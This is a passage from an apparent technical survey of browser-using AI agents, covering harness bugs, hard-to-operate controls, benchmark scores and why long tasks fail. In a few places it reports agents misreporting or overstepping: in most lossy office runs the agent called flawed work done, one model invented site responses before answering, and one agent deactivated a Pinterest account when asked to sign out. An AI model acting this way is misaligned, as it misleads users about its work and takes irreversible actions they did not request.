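| Observation | The next view contains what the model needs | A value appeared only when the pointer rested on a chart |

The misplaced clicks came from a difference in image size. The harness sent 1920 × 1080 screenshots, but the service that ran the model shrank them to about 1440 × 810 before the model received them. The model gave coordinates for the smaller image, and the harness applied them to the full-size page. On one film site, the model located a "Movie" button at roughly (284, 396), but the button was at about (379, 528), so the click landed too high and too far left.

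The agent's clicks missed because the service was shrinking its screenshots, though in the trajectory it looked as if the model had poor aim. Of 1,312 clicks in one run, none was to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810. Han found the cause by giving the model an artificial image with six markers at known positions and checking the coordinates it returned. The repaired harness shrinks each screenshot to a known size itself and scales the coordinates back up. On a real page, the agent had missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels, and after the repair it came within 5 pixels of each. On 24 tasks, successes rose from 8 to 20. The new version included other changes, but Han credits most of the gain to the coordinate fix.

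The parsing failure began with the model, which sometimes added markers that normally separate the turns of a conversation. The harness typed them into the page as if they were part of a search. Because each reply became part of the history, the markers reappeared in later steps. This affected 15 of 305 local runs. Agents succeeded in 7.7% of the affected runs that Han could score and 41.7% of the unaffected ones. In another run, the model invented a whole sequence of steps in one reply, including the site's responses, and submitted an answer without seeing the data. The harness now removes the markers and keeps only the first action in each reply.

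Some execution failures were mismatches between the instructions and the software. The prompt instructed the model to end its text with a line break to press Enter, but the original harness never pressed the key. Of 356 typing actions, 79 ended with a line break, so the agent waited for results from searches that had never been submitted.

Han's harness gives the model feedback by comparing the page's address, title, number of elements, text length, scroll positions and focus before and after each action. If nothing has changed, it tells the model which element was under the pointer. The first version checked only the outer page, so when a click inside an iframe worked, the harness reported no change and the model abandoned the action. The later version also checks the frame. If a physical click in a frame has no effect, the harness sends the click directly to the element through the DOM.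 This let the agent operate a country list on an embedded dashboard after its earlier attempts had all failed.

In ten tasks where the agent kept repeating useless actions, Han added accurate notes saying that nothing had changed. The model acknowledged the notes in its reasoning but continued as before, and all ten tasks still failed. Han therefore limited certain actions in the harness, which now blocks further attempts and gives the reason.

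Each submission combined several repairs, so the rise from 31 to 57 cannot be divided among them. The first submission already included the coordinate repair, so the 26-point rise excludes its benefit. About 7 of the first 10 points gained came from finishing more tasks before the time limit. Each score comes from a single run on live sites, with one model. Han never submitted the original harness, but with the same model it solved none of ten local tasks. There is good evidence that harness faults can look like model errors, but it does not show how common such faults are in other agents.

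### Controls that remain awkward

Most links and buttons need one click and produce a visible result. Other controls hold a setting, need several coordinated actions, or appear outside the image the agent receives.

An agent that works from screenshots can fail on an ordinary dropdown menu. When a site uses the browser's built-in menu, the browser draws the list of options outside the page, and Han's screenshots did not include it. In one task, the agent clicked the same menu nine times and gave up. Han added an action that finds the menu at the coordinates the agent chooses and sets the option by name. The action allows small differences in spelling, such as "Vietnam" for "Viet Nam", and returns the available options if no name matches.

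Typing can also fail because keystrokes go to whichever element has the focus, so after a slightly misplaced click the text may go to another field or nowhere. In 15 of 70 development tasks, the model entered the same text more than once. Han replaced the separate click and typing actions with a single action that selects the field, clears it, types the text, and reads back the contents. Together with the repaired Enter key, this change raised successes on ten selected tasks from two to four.

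Date pickers come in two main forms. A built-in date field accepts a typed value in a fixed format, and Han's harness converts dates to that format. Many travel and booking sites build their own calendar instead. The agent has to move to the right month and pick a day from a grid of small, similar cells, and for a hotel stay it has to do this twice. If it misreads the month heading, it can select a date in the wrong month even when it clicks the intended number.

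A slider's value depends on the position of its handle, so the agent has to drag the handle, release it and read the result. If a price slider is 200 pixels wide and runs from 0 to 1,000 euros, each pixel is worth 5 euros, so a small error that would not matter when clicking a button changes the filter. Some sliders also accept arrow keys or have a number box beside them, which lets the agent set the value more precisely.

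Nested menus often stay open only while the pointer is over them. The agent has to rest the pointer on one item, wait for the submenu, see it in a new screenshot, and move there without crossing an area that closes it. A harness without a separate hover action cannot do this reliably. When Han made hovering available and fixed the coordinates, the agent solved four of five tasks that depended on values shown on hover, up from none.

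Toggles are the best-documented problem. Viswanathan Ramesh and colleagues tested eight models on 200 instances of tasks such as switching off marketing cookies or hiding a profile, across 28 live websites. The agent received screenshots with numbered boxes and a text description of the controls. Three models judged each run by majority vote, and their verdicts agreed with human labels in 95.5% of 200 sample runs. The table shows how many tasks failed directly because of each type of control, for three of the eight tested models.

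| Control | Tasks that include it | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 172 | 7 | 41 | 20 |
| Button | 111 | 3 | 31 | 26 |
| Dropdown | 93 | 2 | 25 | 9 |
| Toggle | 98 | 18 | 49 | 49 |
| Checkbox | 40 | 6 | 17 | 19 |
| Radio button | 20 | 5 | 7 | 2 |

Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the eight models, failed 18% of the tasks with toggles because of a toggle, but only 4% of the tasks with links because of a link. Comparisons between models are less reliable because the counts omit runs that reached the time or step limit. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 has no failures attributed to toggles, but it completed only 54 of the 98 tasks with toggles and ran out of time or steps in 69 of all 200 tasks. Newer models have replaced all three in the table. The test has no separate category for sliders or date pickers.

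A toggle is harder for an agent to operate than a link because a click reverses its setting. The agent has to work out whether the toggle is on or off, sometimes only from a colour or the position of a small knob, and leave it alone if it is already set correctly. To test this, Viswanathan Ramesh and colleagues ran 62 tasks twice, once with the settings on and once with them off. Most tasks asked the agent to switch something off, so when the setting was already off, the right response was to do nothing.

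Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded from both starting positions in 22 of the 62 tasks. In another 19 it succeeded only when the setting was initially on, and in 8 only when the setting was initially off, which suggests a bias towards clicking. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded from both positions in 47 tasks and showed no such bias. GPT-5.1 did slightly better when the setting was initially off. A model that clicks an inactive toggle may have located it correctly but misread its state. An accessibility tree could help if developers have labelled the state correctly, but the study did not compare kinds of input.

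Some settings also need confirmation. On the games site Steam, Gemini 3 Pro correctly switched off two communication options but never scrolled down to "Save Changes", so the site discarded both changes. Choosing the wrong option can do more damage. Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated a Pinterest account when it was asked to sign out.

Success on these tasks varied between attempts. In a subset of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90% at least once in three attempts, but only 51% all three times. The subset was chosen to include every task the model had failed on its first attempt, so these figures understate its reliability on the whole test.

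### Office work from screenshots

The strongest evidence that recent models can operate a complicated interface comes from Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a December study by a company that compares AI models. Its main test has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent receives a short brief and input files, edits the files in the browser and saves them. It works from screenshots, without an accessibility tree or document text, and acts through clicks and keystrokes. A fixed program, rather than an LLM judge, checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

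The harness is built on the open-source software Browser Use and has 15 browser tools, plus a tool for combining several actions in one call and a tool for ending the task. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and all have a two-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% at their maximum effort settings. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These scores are averages that include partial credit, so a score of 98% does not mean that a model completed 98% of the tasks without error.

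Terra, Opus 5.5, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Artificial Analysis examined the points lost by seven models and found that misreading caused most of the losses, from 48% to 100% depending on the model. For the leading models, these are percentages of a small total.

Two tasks where the agent must follow a drawn line accounted for most of the points the leading models lost, including all of Opus 5.5's and more than 90% of Astra's. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100%, Astra 99.9%, Terra 99.6% and Sol 99.5%. These two tasks make up less than 4% of the total, so Opus must have lost roughly half the available points on them. Even a model that clicks without error can therefore have trouble with one kind of visual detail. Artificial Analysis tried several ways to make the tasks harder, but found none that was fair and still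 separated the best models on browser use.

In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations. An agent has little reason to doubt a misread value, because the click worked, the file saved and the page shows no error message. Checking the screen against the page's text might catch such errors, but it is hard to do well. When Han gave WebFovea a tool for this, the agent used it in five of six selected tasks and corrected none of them. It searched for short, ambiguous labels, one of which matched 124 elements.

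Repeating the task only partly solves the problem, and Artificial Analysis concludes that retries don't help much. For Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Haiku 5.5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong on every attempt. The rest were on items the model got right at least once, so another attempt can produce a better file. But the user would need to know which file was right, and the agent's own report usually wouldn't show that.

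It is fair to say that the best models have "solved" these office tasks, but not operating websites in general. Office for the web is one stable product whose three applications have similar menus, and the models were probably trained on many descriptions and pictures of it. A high score on these tasks doesn't show how well an agent would handle a hotel's custom calendar, a toggle with unclear colours, or a shop that has moved its checkout button since last week. The tasks also changed documents in a test folder, where a mistake does far less harm than a wrong order or application.

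Editing files through a browser is expensive even when it works. Artificial Analysis gave the models the same briefs and files without a browser, but with tools to run code, view an image and end the task. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way. An average attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while one by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. The difference was larger on 25 longer banking tasks, which had a median of ten source files and allowed 350 to 900 turns. On those tasks, code cost about 80% less than the browser for Terra and 90% less for Luna.

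## Why success falls as tasks get longer

An agent can locate buttons almost perfectly and still fail most long tasks, because each additional step is another chance to open the wrong product, lose track of a requirement or misread a price.

### Compounding and recovery

Suppose a task needs n steps in a row, each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and one failed step ruins the task. The agent gets past the first step with probability p, past the first two with probability p × p, and so on, so

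P(success) = pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 45% | 13% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.6% | 96% | 85% | 67% | 45% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. To complete 90% of 100-step tasks, it could make only about one fatal error every 950 steps.

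The formula is too harsh, because an agent that opens the 4.5-quart pot by mistake can go back. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs. An error then does lasting harm with probability e(1 − r), and

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

An agent that makes errors on 2% of its steps and repairs none of them completes 13% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs 80% of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors drops to 0.4% per step and success rises to 67%. Halving the error rate to 1% without repairs would raise success only to 37%. But repairs take extra steps. At a 2% error rate, the agent makes about two errors in 100 steps, and repairing 80% of them at ten steps each adds about 16 steps, which may push the run past a fixed step limit. Some errors, such as sending an application to the wrong employer, can't be repaired.

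### Where the assumptions fail

The per-step success rate, p, varies across real tasks, so using its average in the formula can underestimate how many long tasks an agent completes. Suppose an agent does half its tasks on sites where 99.9% of steps succeed and half on sites where 97% do. The average is 98.45%, which gives a predicted success rate of 21% over 100 steps. The agent would actually complete about 48% of the tasks. This includes 90% of those on the easier sites and 5% of those on the harder ones. Over 200 steps, the formula predicts 4%, but the agent would complete about 41%.

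Errors are also correlated. If an agent records a wrong price at step 10, that spoils the comparison at step 60 even if the agent makes no new mistakes. An agent that misreads a detail once may also misread it on every attempt.

The formula also assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the chance of failing at a given moment, after surviving until then, stays the same throughout a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested this assumption on data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The data covered research-engineering tasks and the time a person needs for each. Ord found that a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human working time explained the results well. An agent's 50% time horizon, the task length in human working time at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay.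 An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

This is the pⁿ formula with human minutes in place of steps. Minutes and steps can't be converted into each other, because a person may need ten minutes to read a page that an agent reads in one step, but only two seconds to set a slider that takes the agent six steps.

Ord dropped the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(λt)ᵏ). Here λ sets the general level of the hazard, and k determines how it changes over time. The hazard is constant if k = 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. For every AI model k was below 1, usually about 0.6, and for people it was about 0.37.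 The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon itself | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents should therefore do better on very long tasks than the half-life suggests, and worse on short ones. If an agent's 50% horizon is one hour, its 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard and about 3 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible, but considers all estimates of 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

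The average hazard can fall even if agents don't improve as they work. In the example of the easy and hard sites, the hazard on each site is constant, but most tasks on the hard sites fail early. The runs that survive to step 100 are therefore mostly on easy sites, which lowers the average hazard.

### Odysseys

Odysseys, a set of 200 tasks, provides the most detailed evidence on long web tasks. Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people in the US and UK, who labelled stretches of their own Chrome history as tasks. Of the 2,380 labelled stretches, 696 passed checks for accuracy, feasibility and quality. GPT-5.4 chained related stretches into 90 longer tasks and expanded others into 80 hard tasks, which people then reviewed. The researchers wrote the remaining 30 from their own needs. Agents work on the live web with a limit of 100 steps. They search, compare and sometimes fill a basket or write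 a document, but the tasks avoid purchases and form submissions.

Each task has between 3 and 12 rubric items, averaging 6.1. For example, one item is that the Le Creuset page confirms whether the 5.5-quart size comes in light green. An LLM judge checks every item separately, and a task counts as perfect only if all items pass. On 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, this method agreed with human verdicts on 92.6% of tasks. A judge that gave one verdict on each whole trajectory agreed on 75.2%.

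The table shows the percentage of perfect tasks in the original tests, from April 2026.

| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 | 33.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1 | 17.4 | 4.6 | 13.5 |

Easy tasks have at most five planned stages on one or two sites. Medium tasks have six to eight stages or at least four sites, and hard tasks go beyond that. But the columns don't isolate the effect of length. Of the 109 hard tasks, 80 came from a procedure that instructed GPT-5.4 to write deep, multi-hour tasks, so they may be harder at each stage as well as longer.

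### More steps, more success

Within the 100-step limit, agents completed almost no tasks in the first 15 steps or so. Their success rate climbed between about steps 20 and 70 and began to level off after 80. But when Jang and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 up to 200 steps, its success rate kept rising, from 44.5% by step 100 to 59.5% by step 150 and 76.5% by step 200, with no sign of slowing. On a subset of 76 hard tasks, it rose from about 10% to 64.5%.

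This is consistent with the pⁿ formula, where n is the number of steps a task requires. A higher step limit doesn't change n, but it gives the agent time to finish and to repair its errors. The extra time helps only if the agent is making progress. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B completed one of the same 76 tasks by step 100 and no others by step 200, and only about a tenth of its runs used up all their steps. Opus 4.6 still ran out of steps on 29 of the 200 tasks. Even if all those runs had succeeded, its success rate would have been 86%, so it failed at least 14% of the tasks for some other reason.

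Long runs are slow. A hundred steps took Opus 4.6 about 30 minutes and cost about $2.50. Jang and colleagues therefore also measure trajectory efficiency, which is each task's rubric score divided by the number of steps, averaged over all N tasks:

efficiency = (1/N) Σ sᵢ/nᵢ.

A perfect task finished in 50 steps has an efficiency of 2%, and one finished in 100 steps has an efficiency of 1%. GPT-5.4 was the most efficient at 1.15%, compared with 1.06% for Opus 4.6, partly because it averaged two actions per step while Opus always took one. With 200 steps, Opus's efficiency was 1.08%, so its later steps were about as productive as its earlier ones.

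The measure is a poor basis for choosing an agent. An agent that completes half the rubric items in 25 steps scores 2%, the same as one that completes all of them in 50, so an agent can look efficient by completing the easy items and then stopping. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.12%, almost the same as GPT-5.4, although it completed only 10.5% of the tasks.

### Why 11% is not a per-step success rate

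The evidence from Odysseys doesn't support the conclusion that Opus 4.6 gets 97.8% of its steps right on hard tasks, even though 0.978¹⁰⁰ is about 0.11. The 97.8% figure matches its score on easy tasks by coincidence.

Many runs stopped because they reached the limit, without any single fatal step. Opus reached it on 39% of all tasks, and doubling the limit raised its success on hard tasks about sixfold. If every task were a chain of 100 steps, no fixed per-step success rate could account for both results. An agent's step count also includes detours, repeated clicks and repairs that the task itself doesn't require. An agent could make an error at every fifth step, correct each one and still succeed.

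The same 11% could come from very different sets of tasks. Opus might have an 11% chance on each hard task, or it might always complete 12 of the 109 and never complete the other 97. The rubric scores suggest that successes cluster in some tasks. On hard tasks, Opus satisfied an average of 53.2% of the items. If each task had six items and each item passed independently at that rate, Opus would satisfy every item on about 2% of tasks (0.532⁶), but it did so on 11%. Measuring a per-step rate would require labeling the steps of many trajectories as right or wrong and recording which errors the agent later repaired.

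### How long runs go wrong

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus most often researched for too long. In 6 of the 12 runs where it scored zero, it kept gathering information until it ran out of steps and never produced the document the user wanted. More steps did not always fix this. On a New York weekend task in the 200-step test, it spent 140 steps comparing one hotel group's rates across every weekend in May and never wrote the trip summary. In a task about clinical trials, it had seven or eight useful tabs open when it switched to fetching the data with a script. The document stayed empty, and every rubric item failed.

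GPT-5.4 more often stopped too early. In 4 of its 7 zero-score tasks, it wrote a long, correct plan of which pages to visit, then ended the run with an empty action after a few steps, sometimes without having used the browser at all.

Both models got stuck on tasks with many parallel parts. In one task, a user wants to visit all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums in a summer, with a game, a hotel and a place to eat for each, and the cheapest way to travel between them. That makes 90 things to find and 29 journeys to price. Opus takes one action per step, so it could not have finished within 100 steps even without errors. The step limit alone doesn't explain why both models scored zero on all such tasks. They never got past the first phase, such as collecting schedules. Jang and colleagues suggest dividing this kind of work among several agents.

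*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader classification of failures, with seven categories, and one failed run can belong to several. Its test, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. It defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that could complete it, so a purchase that needs eight actions is a short task even if an agent takes 50 steps and fails.

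| Category | Example from the web |
|---|---|
| Environment | After a slow page load, the agent edits one person's profile while believing it has reached another's |
| Instruction | The task asks for a product detail that the site doesn't list, and the agent makes one up |
| False assumption | The agent enters an invented name and email address although the user has forbidden it |
| Planning error | The agent looks for the top-voted answer in a list sorted by date |
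| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent filters for new items, then much later puts a refurbished one in the basket |
| History error accumulation | A click fails, and the agent repeats it for many steps |
| Memory limitation | Figures from the top of a long list drop out of the context window while the agent scrolls |

The last three occur mainly in long tasks. Forgetting differs from memory limitation in that the forgotten instruction is still in the model's input.

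An LLM judge assigned the failure categories for more than 3,100 trajectories. It agreed well with one human annotator on a sample of 40, and somewhat better than two human experts agreed with each other. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. Their totals support this conclusion better for planning than for memory. Forgetting, memory limitation and false assumptions together make up 27.5% of the failures across all four areas, although the share may be higher in the longest tasks.

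The researchers made longer web tasks by joining separate WebArena tasks. Success dropped sharply once a task combined more than a few parts, rather than declining evenly as it would with a constant hazard. The drop came sooner on the web than in operating systems or databases. METR's data show the opposite pattern, a falling hazard. Joined tasks force an agent to handle unrelated goals, which may explain the sudden drop. The models tested, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind current ones.

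### Odysseys after April 2026

Later results on Odysseys are much higher. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (September 2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters completed 66.3% of tasks perfectly, using the same kind of judge as the original tests. The largest gains came from changing the harness so that the model writes programs to control the browser. In *Webwright*, by Lu, Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 completed 60.1% of the tasks with such a harness. *CUAWright*, by Lu, Lee and colleagues (October 2026), reports the results below for a successor to that harness.

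| Model and harness | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, screenshots and clicks (April) | 80.0 | 58.7 | 3.7 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.4, CUAWright | 95.6 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.5, CUAWright | 93.3 | 89.1 | 85.3 | 88.0 |

The first two rows use the same model, so its abilities alone cannot have caused the sharp drop on hard tasks in April. With GPT-5.5, the success rate is only eight points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones. The low scores from the spring therefore don't show the limit of what agents can do on long browsing tasks.

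The gain may come partly from making fewer decisions that can fail. CUAWright also stops at 100 steps, but a single step can run a script that opens 30 pages and saves what it finds. If this cuts 100 decisions to 30, and each succeeds 99% of the time, success rises from 37% to 74% under the compounding formula. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because 100 steps allow far more work in CUAWright than in a harness that clicks once per step. Odysseys tasks also consist of looking things up and assembling results, so a score of 88% is weak evidence of how well an agent would place orders or submit applications.

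### OSWorld 2.0

Long computer tasks that go beyond browsing remain harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, across desktop programs and 31 self-hosted websites. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It reads the company's policy, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and takes an employee number from an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim.

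A program, helped in places by an LLM judge, checks each task's final result against an average of 27 checkpoints. The partial score counts every checkpoint the agent passes, while full completion requires passing all of them. In June 2026 the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

The models fully completed a smaller share of longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model that XLANG Lab compared completed any task that takes more than 163 minutes. Each percentage is based on few tasks, but the decline is clear. More steps did not help GPT-5.5, which completed about 14% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. In this respect, its results were more like those of Qwen3.5-9B on Odysseys than those of Opus 4.6.

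Recovering from errors and repairing them made up less than 7% of the agents' activity. Because recovery affects success on long tasks, this is a promising place to improve. The small share does not by itself show a low repair rate, since an agent that made few errors would also make few repairs. But XLANG Lab's other findings make it unlikely that the agents made few errors. The agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check.

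Scores have since risen. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are partial scores on the subset of tasks that run without internet access. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, a little over half as long as Sol.

On the wider test, Opus 5 has a partial score of 68.3% but fully completes only 31.4% of the tasks, according to published results that Lu and colleagues cite. It leaves something wrong or unfinished in the rest.

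## How agents lose track of a long task

An agent can click accurately for a hundred steps and still put the wrong item in the basket, because each decision depends on its record of earlier ones. The harness and the model have to carry this record, called the task state, from step to step, and they can lose parts of it without any visible error.

### Where an agent keeps the task state

Most agents keep task state in several places at once.

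| Place | What it holds | How the agent loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The request, recent pages, actions and the model's reasoning | Old pages crowd out the goal, or the harness drops a page that contained a needed fact |
| Running summary | A short account of earlier steps, which the model rewrites as it goes | A rewrite omits a constraint or a failed attempt |
| Notes file | Facts the model chose to write down, such as prices | The model never wrote the fact down, or the fact has since changed |
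| Plan | The remaining stages | Something unexpected happens and the model follows the old plan |
| Open tabs and page settings | Pages found, filters and options selected, items in the basket | The site resets a filter, and the agent believes it is still set |

An agent is least likely to lose track of the user's original request, because the harness normally sends it to the model again with every call. Requirements the user adds later and facts the agent finds along the way don't have this protection.

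Savadikar and colleagues express the general problem as an update rule, Cₜ₊₁ = U(x, Cₜ, oₜ, rₜ, aₜ). The harness builds the next record from the task x, the old record Cₜ, the current page oₜ, and the model's reasoning rₜ and action aₜ. The record is a good substitute for the full history if the model would act the same way with either one. This requires the record to show how much of the task is done. The agent also has to recognise which facts will matter later, and the record has to keep them until they are needed.

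A summary that the model rewrites at every step is especially likely to lose facts. If each rewrite has a 98% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has a 45% chance of surviving 40 rewrites (0.98⁴⁰). Some harnesses instead keep the model's earlier reasoning and actions and discard the old pages. Savadikar and colleagues found that this was not enough to make agents reliable on long tasks.

### How a light green pot turns white

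In the Dutch oven task, an agent can lose a constraint without misclicking. Suppose the first shop sells the light green 5.5-quart pot for $380, and the agent has moved on to the second shop.

1. At step 12, the agent selects light green and writes "colour set to light green" in its notes.
2. At step 13, it selects 5.5 quarts. The shop reloads the options and resets the colour to white, the default.
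3. At step 14, it reads a price of $345 and records it for the light green pot. The light green pot actually costs $395 here.
4. At step 20, the context window is nearly full, so the harness asks the model for a summary. The model writes: "5.5-quart pot found at both shops, $380 and $345. Next: add the cheaper one."
5. At step 22, the agent adds the pot. The basket lists a white 5.5-quart pot at $345, which matches the summary.

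The request still includes "light green", but the summary presents the choice of pot as settled, so the agent has little reason to check the colour. The error occurs at step 13 and becomes visible in the basket nine steps later, when the page that showed the reset is no longer in the model's input. Besides correcting the colour, the agent would have to go back to the first shop, because the second shop's price of $395 is higher.

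Gaur and Lane give a hypothetical example with a different cause. An agent is buying wireless headphones for under $200 when a cookie notice covers the "Add to Cart" button. It accepts the notice and proceeds as if it had added the headphones. When it finds the cart empty, it starts a new search and begins to buy a wired pair for $350. Gaur and Lane blame the four full pages in the agent's context for obscuring the request. In the Dutch oven example, the agent still goes wrong after step 20, even though its context is short and tidy.

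### Loops and lost objectives

Gaur and Lane argue that agents fail more because of how they observe pages than because of how much they can store. The two studies they cite support part of this view.

*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that agents fail mainly by looping and losing their objectives, not by running out of context. The study used 56 tasks on live websites that an agent using a Claude model had already completed. The researchers split each task into two dependent parts. For example, the agent might first look for hotels near a certain airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens, and they left the browser on the last unrelated site. A run succeeded only if it passed all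 of the task's checkpoints, which averaged 4.5 per task.

With no unrelated history, o4-mini completed 46.2% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 44.4%. At 150,000 tokens, o4-mini completed 21.2% and GPT-4.1 completed 2.7%. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in each way at each context length.

| Model | Success | Looped until the step limit | Too slow for the step limit | Stopped too early |
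|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8 | 16.7 | 35.0 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4 | 44.3 | 32.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 | 27.0 | 21.2 | 40.0 | 11.6 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 2.7 |

Looping was the most common failure for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 more often ran out of steps while exploring, frequently in the wrong part of a site or on the wrong site. The prompt told the agents how to break out of loops, but most kept repeating the same useless action.

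Agents also lost their objectives outright. In 72% of its runs, GPT-4.1 never returned to the right website. Agents that failed to return usually continued the last unrelated task. For instance, an agent that should have been looking for the map of a Six Flags park in Mexico might keep searching Yelp for restaurants. In a milder case, an agent returned to the cruise company's site but ran a general search, without the required route from Miami to the Bahamas, and then stopped.

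The phrase "not by running out of context" is Gaur and Lane's interpretation. None of the study's failure categories involves a full context window, but success fell steeply as the agents' history grew. However, every run with inserted history also began on the wrong website, with an unrelated task as the most recent one, and success dropped sharply as soon as there was any unrelated history. The study therefore shows that irrelevant history can greatly reduce success well before the window is full, but it doesn't separate the effect of the history's length from that of the distraction.

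Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in nearly half of its runs on WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 WebArena tasks, in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. An automated analyser sorted the failed runs by fixed rules, counting a run as stuck if its last few actions were identical or if it kept repeating a short sequence of actions and pages. Its labels matched human labels on 37 of 40 sample failures, including all ten stuck runs.

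Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in 48.4% of its runs. It stopped with a wrong result in 9.5%, made no reasonable attempt in 6.4%, and failed in some other way in 11.1%. In total, 75.4% of runs failed, and about 64% of those failures were stuck runs. In a November 2026 revision of the paper, Wang and colleagues report that getting stuck accounts for 42% to 49% of failures across several models on the full set of 812 WebArena tasks. The 48.4% figure isn't directly comparable with that range because it is a share of all runs, not just failed ones.

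An agent may repeat a step for reasons unrelated to memory. Han's harness sometimes failed to press Enter after a search, so a model that retried the search would look stuck. To find the cause of a failure, the analyser compares each failed run with successful ones and marks the first step where they clearly diverge. In one task, the agent had to find where "The Chair" was filmed in Pennsylvania. At step 3 it opened the page of a 2007 film with the same title, and its later steps followed from that mistake.

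### Where failed runs diverge from successful ones

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) introduces WebStep, a test for systematically examining this kind of divergence, with 1,800 tasks on ten self-hosted websites. Each site runs on an explicit model of its state, so the test can automatically record which items an agent opened, which facts it saw and which filters it set.

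The researchers divide success into exploration and execution. Exploration is the share of runs in which the last item the agent opened before it first took a final action, such as adding something to the cart, was the right one. Execution is the success rate among those runs. Coverage is the share of the relevant facts the agent saw. The table gives all three as percentages, along with the average number of clicks and other interface actions per task.

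| Agent | Success | Exploration | Execution | Coverage | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7 | 47.3 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4 | 43.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1 | 49.2 | 73.9 | 80.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2 | 66.3 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 22.1 |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 82.7 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 96.8 | 19.7 |
| Anthropic's agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3 | 91.0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 14.3 |

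The three small models have similar success rates but behave differently. UI-TARS finds the right item more often than GUI-Owl but then makes more mistakes with it. Fara looks at the least information of the three. UI-TARS saw 80% of the relevant facts but chose the right item in only 49% of its runs. This suggests it often failed to use what it had seen, although a single missing fact can also cause a wrong choice.

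Chung, Byun and colleagues locate errors by comparing a failed run with a successful run on the same task and finding the last state that both visited. They classify the divergence by the type of action that follows, not by step number, so the results don't show whether errors become more common late in a run.

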